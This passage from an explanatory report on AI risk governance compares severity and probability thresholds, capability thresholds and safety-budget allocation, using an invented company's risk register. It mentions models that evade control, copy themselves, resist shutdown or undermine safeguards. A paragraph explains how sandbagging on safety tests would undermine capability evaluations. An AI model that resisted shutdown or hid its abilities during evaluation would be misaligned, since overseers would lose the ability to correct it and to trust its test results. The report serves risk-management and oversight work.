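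OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher bar. Its term "severe harm" covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. R5 meets this definition, but R4 falls far short of it. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

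The right threshold depends on how well the company can rank the risks below it. The invented matrix gives the same severity score to all losses above $10 million, which is a reason to set the threshold there. With a threshold of $1 billion, a 1-in-200 chance of losing $900 million stays in the ranking and scores 5, although its expected loss is more than four times the data leak's. A company that uses a logarithmic scale reaching into the trillions can set a higher threshold.

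Using deaths and dollars as alternative limits also leaves a small gap. An accident that kills 40 people and does $900 million in damage falls below both limits, even though the total harm is $1.3 billion if the company values each death at $10 million, as it does elsewhere in its register. Adding the two harms together would close the gap, but the company would then need an agreed dollar value for a life, which it can avoid by keeping the limits separate.

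### Limiting the threshold to certain kinds of harm

Under SB 53, a large enough harm isn't sufficient. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
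- evading the control of its developer or user

R5 fits the first item, unless the help consists of information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which the law excludes. R4 is less clear. If a person plans an attack on a power grid and the model only helps, that person is arguably overseeing the model, and the risk is not "catastrophic" under the law even though the damage is twice the limit. If the model carries out the same attack by itself, the risk is "catastrophic". That distinction may make sense in a law about AI developers, but the harm to people who lose electricity is the same in both cases, so a company shouldn't copy the distinction into its own threshold without a reason.

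The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May 2026 to show how it meets the code and SB 53. The framework covers all four risks, but harmful manipulation isn't one of the three capabilities that OpenAI tracks most closely under its own policy, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

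The four rules treat the company's two largest risks differently:

| Rule | R4: Help with an attack on infrastructure | R5: Help with a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Separate treatment | Separate treatment |
| SB 53 | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Separate treatment, unless the information is public |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | No separate treatment | Severe enough |
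| EU code's list | Must assess, if it is a cyberattack | Must assess |

A list is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate the size of the harm before deciding whether to look into it. However, it can't include dangers that its authors didn't think of. The simplest remedy is to remove a risk from the ranking if it is on the list *or* above the severity threshold.

### Whether irreversible harm is enough

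OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could reach the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
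4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Irreversibility counts here only when the harm is also severe, which seems right. Deleting the only copy of a customer's photos is irreversible, and so is sending an embarrassing email. If irreversibility alone were enough, the company would soon have more harms on its separate list than on its ordinary one. Irreversibility works better as a reason to lower the severity threshold. For example, the company could treat permanent harms separately starting at $100 million and repairable ones starting at $1 billion.

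The fifth criterion excludes slow harms in their early stages, and by the time they meet it, it may be too late to prepare. For example, businesses and governments might gradually hand so many decisions to AI systems that people lose the ability to take them back. In the early years, this harm would be neither immediate nor inevitable because people could still reverse course, so it wouldn't meet the criterion.

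### How plausible a catastrophe has to be

If the threshold had no plausibility requirement, a one-in-a-quadrillion risk would meet it if someone submitted it to the register with an enormous loss. The company would then have to give separate treatment to any imaginable event that would kill more than 50 people.

OpenAI's first criterion is a good way to prevent this, because whoever proposes the risk has to explain how the harm would happen but doesn't need to put a number on it. R5 passes easily, since researchers have already broken such an attack into steps. A claim that the model might somehow destroy civilization would fail. The drawback is that a real danger would also fail if nobody understands its mechanism yet.

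SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts this with the version of New York's RAISE bill then before legislators, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If "probable" means more likely than not, neither R4 nor R5 would qualify in any year. A plausibility requirement that strict makes the severity threshold a test of likelihood again, which excludes rare catastrophes.

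### Probability limits in aviation, nuclear power and chemical transport

Taking R5 out of the ranking doesn't reduce the danger, so the company still needs a rule for handling R5. One option is a risk threshold, a limit on how probable a given harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviews how other industries use such limits. Sixteen AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that year to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they didn't have to define them by probability.

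The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours equals about 1 in 114,000 a year for an aircraft that flies continuously (8,760 hours). R5, at 1 in 2,000 a year, is 57 times as likely and would kill far more people than a plane crash. However, the comparison depends on whether an AI model is treated as one aircraft or a fleet. A fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, each exactly at the limit, would have almost a 1% chance of a crash in a year, and a model with millions of users may be more like a fleet.

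Aviation rules also forbid any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, even if that failure is extremely improbable. AI companies could adopt this rule more easily than the probability limit, because they can check it without estimating a probability. For R5, the company would need a second barrier that doesn't fail for the same reason as the model's filter, such as staff who review suspicious accounts. Anthropic's 2026 security tests would have broken this rule, since one configuration error was enough to let its models reach real companies.

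Nuclear regulators usually set two limits. In the UK, the risk of death that a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This gives a risk in the middle band higher priority than its expected loss alone would. A safeguard that removed a tenth of R5 would be worth up to $25 million a year by expected loss, but under ALARP the company would have to buy it even if it cost somewhat more.

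For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators of nuclear plants and hazardous chemicals often use an F/N curve. It plots a number of deaths, N, against F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *at least* that many people. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph that slopes downward, so larger accidents have to be rarer:

| Limit for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
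|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

These figures, which Koessler and colleagues take from a survey of several industries, differ by a factor of 100,000, so a company could find a limit to copy at almost any level it wanted. The choice of limit hardly matters for R5. An attack with 50,000 deaths counts toward the frequency of accidents with at least 1,000 deaths, and R5's probability of 1 in 2,000 is five times even the more lenient UK limit. The choice matters more if the company is unsure of the probability. At 1 in 100,000, the bottom of its experts' range, R5 would be in the UK's middle band but still 10,000 times the Swiss limit.

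F/N curves count only deaths. If all of R4's $2 billion is damaged equipment and lost business, R4 doesn't appear on the graph, so the company would need a second curve for money.

### What the limit covers

A limit also means little until the company specifies what counts toward it. US regulators once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. Each limit was 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If they had applied 100 in a million to each danger, the permitted risk would have tripled. An AI company that sets one limit for R5 and then splits R5 into ten routes has to divide the limit by ten as well.

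The time period needs the same care. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit a company's yearly planning, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A company that counted only attacks within a year of release could leave out most of R5.

Where the danger existed before AI, they prefer to limit the *increase* that a model causes, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But the baseline for that increase is often unclear. If the company assumes that competitors will release equally dangerous models anyway, it can argue that its own model adds almost nothing, and each competitor can make the same argument.

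### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Few people would trust an AI company's estimate of R5 enough to base a release decision on it, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. It measures danger less directly than a risk threshold, but a company can test whether a model has reached it.

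The conversion requires a model of how the harm would happen. Suppose the company's limit for R5 is 1 in 10,000 a year. It expects someone to use its model in a serious attempt once every 100 years, and thinks that an attacker who completes the laboratory work would cause mass deaths half the time. If the model enables an extra share *s* of attackers to complete that work, the yearly risk it adds is:

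0.01 × s × 0.5 = 0.005s

This is below 0.0001 as long as s is below 2%. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if it would enable an extra 2% of attackers to finish the laboratory work. The company's current estimate for R5, 0.0005, corresponds to an s of 10%, so the company would need safeguards that stop at least four out of five of those attackers.

An increase that small is hard to detect. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core tasks. A trial would need roughly 2,700 people in each group, instead of about 76, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8.6%. In practice, a company has to use cheaper tests and set the threshold low enough to allow for their errors.

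The calculation also shows that risk depends on more than a model's capability. If the number of attempts doubled, the same 2% would carry twice the risk, even with an unchanged model. The company should therefore recalculate the threshold when its view of attackers or defenses changes. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a model *could* cause great harm, without considering how likely that is.

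Setting both kinds of threshold together can help the company prioritize among different dangers. If it sets the same limit on deaths from biological attacks and from cyberattacks, it can work out which AI abilities in each field would reach that limit. If it picks the abilities separately, it may accept 100 times more risk in one field than in the other without noticing.

### OpenAI's thresholds in use

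OpenAI has capability thresholds but doesn't attach probabilities to them. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one from start to finish without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

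Until August 2026, OpenAI had rated none of its models above High in cybersecurity. That month, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

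OpenAI acted without first establishing that Astra had crossed the threshold or estimating the likelihood of a catastrophic cyberattack. In a ranking, that much uncertainty could easily have lowered the risk's priority. Under separate treatment, the uncertainty itself triggered action, which is probably the greatest practical advantage of this approach.

The response was milder than "halt further development". OpenAI paused some activities and continued others under stricter controls. This complies with the policy if those controls meet the Critical standard, but the April 2025 version doesn't specify that standard, so outsiders couldn't check whether they did. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the policy. As of early December, the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest.

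### Severe risks that nobody can measure

OpenAI's second criterion requires that a risk be measurable. This conflicts with the Berkeley profile, which makes tracking unmeasurable risks a high priority. Under OpenAI's policy, a plausible, severe and irreversible risk can be left out of the closest tracking because nobody has built a good test for it.

OpenAI puts such risks in "research categories", where it develops explanations of how the harm could happen, works on tests and shares summaries of its findings where feasible. The categories include models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that undermine their own safeguards, and help with nuclear weapons. But they have no High or Critical thresholds, so no result in these areas automatically stops a release. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the policy applies only to specific, named and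 measurable risks.

A good argument for the criterion is that a rule that stops development at a certain level of ability is useless if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. An untestable threshold would also lead to arguments at every release. Because of these problems, unmeasured risks need a different kind of separate treatment, but no less of it. For example, the company could require senior managers to review them before each major release and set a deadline for producing a test.

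If a company closely tracks only the risks it can measure, it has a reason not to build tests for dangerous abilities, because an ability it can't measure is one it doesn't have to track. Sandbagging, which OpenAI lists as a research category, also threatens the measurements that OpenAI already relies on. A model that sandbags performs differently in safety tests than it would in real use. If a model could hide its ability in biology, the reliability of a reassuring result in that tracked category would depend on whether the model was sandbagging, which OpenAI can't yet measure well enough to track. OpenAI suggests either finding tests that overcome sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

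### Just below the line

With any threshold, a company will treat two nearly identical risks very differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. If the company lowered its estimate of R4's loss from $2 billion to $900 million, the attack would go from separate treatment to last place in the original matrix, with a score of 5. Its expected loss would still be $4.5 million a year, more than that of any ordinary risk in the register.

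Most of this drop comes from the bad matrix used for risks below the threshold. In the logarithmic register, the revised R4 would rate 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and its sum of 9 would tie with the data leak and the hiring output for first place among the remaining risks. Putting a borderline risk on the wrong side of the threshold therefore does much less harm when a company has fixed its ordinary ranking. A second, lower threshold would help too, with senior review above $100 million and strict limits above $1 billion.

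People will also be tempted to underestimate a risk to keep it below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues expect this of risk thresholds, and suggest bringing in outside assessors or having different people estimate each step, so that no one can easily manipulate the result. A severity threshold is harder to manipulate for the largest risks. Someone would have to divide R5's estimated deaths by 1,000 to get down to 50, which any outsider would notice, whereas halving R4's estimated loss would be enough to bring it below the threshold.

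A subtler way to avoid the threshold is to change what counts as one incident. If one flaw in a model let an attacker do $700 million of damage to each of three power companies, a team could record three incidents and keep each under a $1 billion threshold. The company setting the threshold should decide in advance that harms with a common cause count as one incident.

### Many smaller harms

A threshold for single incidents misses harm spread across many small incidents. Suppose bad medical advice from the company's chatbot kills 200 of its 10 million users every year, in unrelated cases of one death each. No case comes near 50 deaths, but the total is eight times R5's average of 25 deaths a year. At $10 million per death, the annual cost is $2 billion.

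This objection is serious if the company treats every risk below the threshold as minor. It is much weaker if the ordinary ranking of those risks works, because a near-certain loss of $2 billion a year would come first in any sensible ranking, including the company's original matrix. The company only has to record the deaths as one yearly risk rather than 200 small ones.

Other industries deal with this by limiting the risk to each individual as well as the risk of large accidents. The bad advice gives each user a 1-in-50,000 chance of death per year. That falls in the middle band of the UK's nuclear limits, where the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A company could add a similar limit for its users so that steady harms also qualify for separate treatment. SB 53 doesn't do this, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident.

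### Benefits that a threshold could block

A severity threshold that ignores likelihood could also stop useful work, such as vaccine research, because of a disaster that was never going to happen. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that capability thresholds can be too restrictive if attackers can't access the model or society has improved its defenses.

One response is to allow more risk where the benefits are larger. Shipping regulators have tried to calculate how much more, using aviation data to work out how much benefit to society should outweigh the risk of one death. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would work poorly for AI because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than the developer earns from it. A revenue measure would also help a company justify a dangerous product by pointing to its sales.

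It helps to separate the threshold from the penalty, because crossing it can trigger something milder than a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it could require the company to inform its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run further in-depth tests. The company loses little by taking these steps if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so it can reasonably take them on weak evidence and save a full halt for cases where the evidence is stronger or the harm can't be undone.

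A company can also restrict the dangerous part of a product and release the rest. In September 2026, after judging that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI planned to make the model available soon. It would limit the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers at first, then extend access for defensive work. Defenders would have to wait longer for those capabilities, but most other customers would lose little.

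## Dividing a limited budget among ordinary and catastrophic risks

The infrastructure attack (R4) and the biological attack (R5) are both catastrophic under the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Even if the invented company treats them separately, it has only one safety budget for all five of its risks. To divide that budget, the company has to compare the measures it could buy, because even a very large risk may have no measure worth the money.

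### Ranking measures instead of risks

Manage 1.2 calls for organizations to prioritize the *treatment* of risks, and the order of treatment can differ from the order of size. In the Playbook, NIST blurs this distinction by writing that risks "deemed more serious" receive more attention and resources. NIST draws it more clearly in *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), noting that a risk's priority isn't necessarily its place in the order of mitigation, since the organization hasn't chosen its responses yet.

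Cox concludes that effective spending on countermeasures "cannot be based on the categories provided by risk matrices." A cell in a matrix gives the likelihood and impact of a risk, but not what a countermeasure would cost or how much of the risk it would remove. Improving the matrix's scales doesn't help, because even an exact expected loss includes neither figure.

Ranking measures by the loss they prevent per dollar can easily give a different order from ranking risks by expected loss. Suppose one risk has an expected loss of $10 million a year, and the best measure against it removes 5% of that, or $500,000. Another risk has an expected loss of $2 million a year, but a measure at the same price removes half of it, or $1 million. The money is then better spent on the smaller risk.

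The alternative is to choose the set of measures that removes the most expected loss without exceeding the budget. (This assumes that expected loss is the right thing to reduce, which some people dispute.)

### Five measures and three budgets

Suppose the company can buy these measures, with all amounts per year:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Expected loss removed | Removed per dollar spent |
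|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better checks for R1 (wrong advice) | $0.1 million | 80% | $0.152 million | $1.52 |
| Data filtering for R2 (data leak) | $0.5 million | 50% | $0.5 million | $1.00 |
| Misuse monitoring for R4 | $2 million | 30% | $3 million | $1.50 |
| Safeguards for R5, first layer | $4 million | 20% | $50 million | $12.50 |
| Safeguards for R5, second layer | $4 million | A further 1% | $2.5 million | $0.63 |

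Nobody has proposed a measure for the discriminatory hiring output (R3).

With $5 million, a company that follows its original matrix scores first buys the measures for R1 and R2, then must choose between R4 and R5, which are tied. If it takes R4 because R4 comes first in the register, it will have spent $2.6 million in total to remove about $3.7 million of expected loss, and the remaining $2.4 million won't cover R5's first layer. The best set is the measures for R1 and R2 plus R5's first layer, which together cost $4.6 million and remove about $50.7 million. The company would have bought this set if it had taken R5 first, so the order of two entries in the register changes the expected loss removed by about $47 million a year.

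The next table compares four ways of choosing. Each of the first three goes down a list and skips any measure that the company can no longer afford:

| Method | $2 million budget | $5 million budget | $8 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix score, R4 before R5 | $0.7 million removed | $3.7 million | $53.7 million |
| Largest expected loss first | $3 million | $50.7 million | $52.5 million |
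| Most removed per dollar first | $0.7 million | $50.7 million | $53.7 million |
| Best set | $3 million | $50.7 million | $53.7 million |

With $8 million, a company that starts with the largest risk spends everything on R5. It would do better to buy only R5's first layer and the measures for R1, R2 and R4, which together cost $6.6 million and remove $1.2 million more in expected loss than spending everything on R5. The second layer is not worth buying in any case, since it costs $4 million and removes $2.5 million in expected loss. Following the matrix order happens to produce the best set at this budget because the company still has enough money when it reaches R5.

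*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) compared such methods in simulations. Simple formulas such as probability times impact sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction for the same cost. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets. The test conditions favored the simple formulas, because the components of each risk were independent and evenly spread, and the measures didn't interact. In the invented register, where the largest loss is 2.5 million times the smallest, spending $5 million according to the matrix achieves only about 7% of the best possible result.

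The $2 million budget shows why the smallest budgets are an exception. The checks for R1 remove slightly more per dollar than the monitoring for R4, so the company buys the checks first and has $1.9 million left, just short of the price of the monitoring. With five measures, the company doesn't need a shortcut anyway, because a spreadsheet can compare all 24 possible sets, counting the second layer only where it adds to the first.

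The size of the budget is also worth questioning. With $3.9 million, the best set of measures removes $3.7 million, but with another $100,000 the company could buy R5's first layer and remove $50 million. A board that fixes the safety budget before seeing the available measures could easily miss this.

NIST's cybersecurity guide describes both approaches. In "fiscal optimization", managers rank the risks from most to least impactful and add up the cost of treating them until the money runs out. In "algorithmic optimization", they calculate the total costs and benefits. NIST calls its methods "equally valid and beneficial to the enterprise". They may be close to equal for a list of similar computer security problems, but they can differ enormously when one of the risks is a catastrophe.

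### Measures that overlap

The table assigns each measure to one risk and adds up the results, but real measures interact. In *Understanding the Value of Countermeasure Portfolios in Information Systems Security*, Kumar, Park and Subramaniam (2008) note that security measures differ in the kinds of attack they can handle, so organizations use them as a portfolio.

Suppose the misuse monitoring for R4 also catches 2% of would-be biological attackers. That removes another $5 million of expected loss, more than the $3 million reduction listed for it in the register. If R5's first layer is already in place, the monitoring can remove only 2% of the remaining expected loss, or $4 million. The monitoring could also make another risk worse. If it requires the company to store more customer conversations, and this raises the yearly chance of a data leak from 20% to 25%, the expected loss from R2 rises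 by $250,000.

Overlap matters most when two measures fail for the same reason. The company might be able to afford only two of three equally expensive safeguards for R5: two filters that each stop 20% of attacks, and a staff review of suspicious accounts that stops 10%. A priority list would put the filters first. But if both filters rely on the same classifier and stop the same attacks, buying both stops only 20%. One filter and the review, if they work independently, would stop 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%.

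Cox (2009) makes the general point in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that when the effects of different measures are uncertain and correlated, funding them from the top of a priority list fails to maximize the benefit, however carefully the list is scored. He recommends choosing the measures together as a portfolio, as an investor would.

Modeling the steps leading to an attack helps the company find measures that cover several risks. Murray and colleagues suggest that if one ability of an AI model opens several routes to harm, developers can concentrate their safeguards on that ability. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk from that route. The company should therefore look for the step that is cheapest to make harder, while checking that attackers can't go around it.

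### How wrong the estimates can be

Companies will struggle to fill in the column for the share of risk removed. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts published mitigations into a common taxonomy, but doesn't evaluate their effectiveness, cost or interactions, all of which a budget calculation needs.

Expert surveys are too broad for the company to learn from them whether a particular filter removes 20% of R5 or 2%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, pragmatic measures lowered the average severity rating of each risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, with larger drops for the more severe risks. The experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce or had existing efforts in mind, or the higher ratings may simply have had more room to fall.

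The company often doesn't need an accurate estimate to choose between measures. With $5 million, it can afford the measures for R1 and R2 either way, so the choice is between R5's first layer and the monitoring for R4. The first layer is the better choice if it reduces R5 by more than $3 million, or 1.2%. The estimated reduction of 20% could be too high by a factor of 16 without changing the decision.

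The company can check the probability of an attack in the same way. If the first layer removes 20%, it is the better purchase as long as R5's yearly probability is above about 1 in 33,000. Below that, the company should buy the monitoring instead. The company's experts gave a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200, most of which is above the threshold.

### Paying for an answer

Sometimes it makes sense to spend part of the budget on finding out more. The value of information is how much the expected result improves from being able to choose after learning the answer.

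Suppose R5's first layer is equally likely to remove 40% of the risk or nothing at all. The average is still 20%, so without further study the company buys it and expects to remove $50 million. A perfect test would tell it in advance whether the safeguard works. If it does, the company buys it and removes $100 million. If it doesn't, the company buys the monitoring for R4 and removes $3 million. The expected result with the test is:

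0.5 × $100 million + 0.5 × $3 million = $51.5 million

The test therefore adds $1.5 million of expected risk reduction. The best set leaves $400,000 of the $5 million unspent, so a test at that price would be a good use of the remainder.

Information about a $250 million risk is worth only $1.5 million here because the test helps only when the safeguard doesn't work, and the company then gains just the $3 million from its second choice. The most valuable study is therefore not always the one about the largest risk or the least certain number.

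An unreliable test could be worth nothing. Suppose it always fails a useless safeguard but also fails a working one 10% of the time. After a failed test, there is still about a 9% chance that the safeguard works:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

Buying the safeguard would then remove an expected $9 million, three times as much as the monitoring. The company should buy it whatever the test result, so it shouldn't pay for the test.

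Murray and colleagues argue that risk models can show where further evaluations would have the greatest impact. A study of R5's probability would help divide this budget only if it could plausibly put that probability below 1 in 33,000. The company might still want a more exact figure for the separate decision of whether R5 is acceptable at all.

Research can also produce safeguards that don't exist yet. Suppose a $400,000 project has a 5% chance of finding a safeguard that removes another 10% of R5, or $25 million a year. The project is worth $1.25 million for each year the safeguard would operate, minus the expected cost of running it. A company would never fund this project if it ranked only measures it can already buy, or if it read "available methods" in Manage 1.2 too literally.

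Companies can waste much of their testing budget. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), 24 of 70 test scenarios could never produce a failure. Spreading 50 trials evenly used 34.2% of them on those scenarios, while an adaptive method that chose each trial based on earlier results used 2.8%. The adaptive method's advantage shrank as the number of trials grew, because after a certain point more trials increased confidence in the results rather than revealing new failures.

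Adaptive testing saves trials on ordinary failures, but a company should be careful about applying it to catastrophes. A scenario that fails on average once in 2,000 trials has a 97.5% chance of passing 50 in a row, so it will usually look the same as one that can't fail. An adaptive method might drop it early unless the company sets a minimum number of trials for scenarios that could lead to mass death.

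### When other people bear the loss

All these calculations include harm to everyone, although the company pays for the measures. Suppose the company is worth $1 billion, so it can't lose more than that. If it counted only its own losses, it would buy neither the first layer for R5 nor the monitoring for R4. Its own expected loss from R5 is 0.0005 × $1 billion, or $500,000 a year, and the first layer would reduce that by $100,000 but cost $4 million. The monitoring for R4 would save the company $1.5 million but cost $2 million.

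Economists call the rest of the harm an external cost. It is a much bigger obstacle than an inaccurate probability, because even a company with perfect estimates would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Making the company pay for the damage afterward helps little, since a court can't collect $500 billion from a business worth $1 billion. A legal duty to have the safeguard beforehand doesn't depend on what the company could later pay.

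Guidance written for enterprises tends to make this worse. The algorithmic method in NIST's cybersecurity guide calculates the cost-benefit "to the enterprise", and its examples of factors that influence priority include financial loss, reputation and shareholder sentiment. The guide also assigns each risk to an owner who "owns the loss" if the risk occurs, but nobody inside the company owns the loss if 50,000 people outside it die.

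The company could address this by recording two expected losses for every risk, its own and everyone's, and using the second to choose measures. The board would then see that it is being asked to spend $4 million mainly for other people's benefit. It might refuse, but it would have to do so openly. NIST's draft on comparing technical risks across an enterprise, which is open for comment until December 7, 2026, would benefit from a column for harm to outsiders.

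### Reserving a share for catastrophic risks

Another response is to set aside a fixed share of the budget for catastrophic risks. NIST's Playbook comes close to this under Manage 2.1, which suggests identifying "resource allocation approaches" for high-risk or highly uncertain systems, but it doesn't mention a reserve.

There are practical reasons to reserve part of the budget for catastrophic risks. Customers complain about wrong advice every day, and the team that fixes it can show results within a month, but nobody can show that a safeguard prevented a biological attack last year. The estimates behind R5 are also easy to dispute, so a manager who wants the money for something else can always find a reason to lower them. NIST's guide mentions that risk owners might accept some risks near the end of a fiscal quarter to boost profitability, and treat them when finances improve. A reserve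 would protect funding for catastrophic risks from these pressures and let researchers plan more than a quarter ahead.

The case against a reserve is that the share is arbitrary. With a $5 million budget, a 10% reserve is $500,000, which can't pay for the measure for either R4 or R5. If the company spends the other $4.5 million in matrix order, it buys the measures for R1, R2 and R4 and again misses R5's first layer. An 80% reserve is $4 million, which buys that layer and leaves enough for R1 and R2. But the company can only find out that 80% works and 10% doesn't by comparing the measures, and once it has compared them, it no longer needs a reserve to choose. A reserve can also be too large, since managers who feel obliged to spend it may buy R5's second layer.

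Quadrifoglio (2021) discusses a similar rule for US homeland security grants, under which the Department of Homeland Security gave every state a minimum amount and then distributed the rest. Critics objected that no reasoned analysis supported spreading the money this way. The comparison is imperfect because the grants spread money over places with very different risks, while the company's reserve would direct it toward the largest risks.

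The Homeland Security program started with the minimum share, whereas most US grant programs with a minimum make an initial allocation first and apply the minimum only if needed. The company could copy the more common approach by choosing the best set of measures, checking what share of the spending goes to catastrophic risks, and asking for a written explanation if that share is below an agreed floor. With a budget of $5 million, 87% of the cost of the best set goes to R5, so a 50% floor would change nothing. The floor would matter if someone had quietly reduced the estimate for R5 to almost zero that year.

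Neither a reserve nor the best set guarantees that the remaining risk is acceptable. R5's first layer lowers the yearly probability from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2,500, and the second layer hardly changes it. If the company's limit for a mass-casualty attack is 1 in 10,000, spending the whole $8 million still leaves R5 at about four times the limit. According to NIST, an organization that lacks the resources to treat an unacceptable risk implicitly accepts it and, at least temporarily, adjusts its tolerance. That may be tolerable for a data leak until the next budget, but for R5 the company should turn off the model's most dangerous biology capabilities or delay the release. Either step may cost it sales but needs little money from the safety budget.

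## Checking a finished prioritization

A board member or outside auditor who receives a completed register seldom has time to redo every estimate. A few checks will still catch most of the errors that push a catastrophic risk down the list. (Catastrophic again means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.)

### Six checks and their signs of failure

The last column applies each check to the invented company's original register and matrix:

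| Check | Sign of failure | Original register |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Category limits and time period | Words such as "unlikely" with no number or period | Passes |
| 2. Unmeasured risks | A blank, a zero or no entry at all | Fails: no entry for a model that attacks outsiders on its own |
| 3. Catastrophic outcomes | They share an impact category with ordinary losses | Fails: an $11 million loss gets the same rating as R5 |
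| 4. Ranges and reasons | Single figures with no source | Fails: every estimate is a single figure |
| 5. Rerun with other values | Only one version of the ranking exists | Fails |
| 6. Events that trigger a new assessment | Only a date for the next review, or nothing | Fails |

The order matters because a reviewer can't rerun the ranking without ranges, and a range of probabilities means little without a time period.

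The reviewer can first ask two people to rate the same entry separately. If they choose different categories because they understood a word differently, the limits are too vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviews 12 safety policies published by AI companies and finds that most have this problem, setting thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is easier to test because it requires a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

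The reviewer should also ask when the company set its limits. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4 exceeded them in hacking tests. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing the model. A company can have a good reason to change a limit, but it should explain any change it makes after seeing the result.

In the second check, a missing entry is harder to spot than a blank or a zero. The reviewer can compare the register with recent incidents and with an outside list, such as the four risks in the EU's code of practice. Companies are unlikely to find every gap themselves, because none of the 12 companies in the study scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk.

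A simple test for the third check is to multiply a risk's estimated loss by ten and see whether its score changes. On the original matrix, R5 scores 5 either way, so the top category is too broad. In the logarithmic register, its sum rises from 11 to 12.

For the fourth, each estimate needs a reason that someone else could dispute. "Expert judgment" is too vague, but "based on a laboratory trial of models from mid-2025" is useful because a reviewer can see from it that the estimate may be out of date.

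### Rerunning the ranking

The fifth check is a sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating a result with other plausible inputs to see what changes. The company's experts put R5's yearly probability between 0.00001 and 0.005. R4, the attack on infrastructure, has an expected loss of $10 million a year:

| R5's probability | R5's expected loss per year | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $2.5 billion | R5 |
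| 0.0005 | $250 million | R5 |
| 0.00002 | $10 million | Tie |
| 0.00001 | $5 million | R4 |

The order of the two attacks depends on the estimate and reverses at 1 in 50,000, but R5 stays above the three ordinary risks throughout. The board can therefore rely on the finding that the two attacks are the largest risks, but should be less sure which ranks first.

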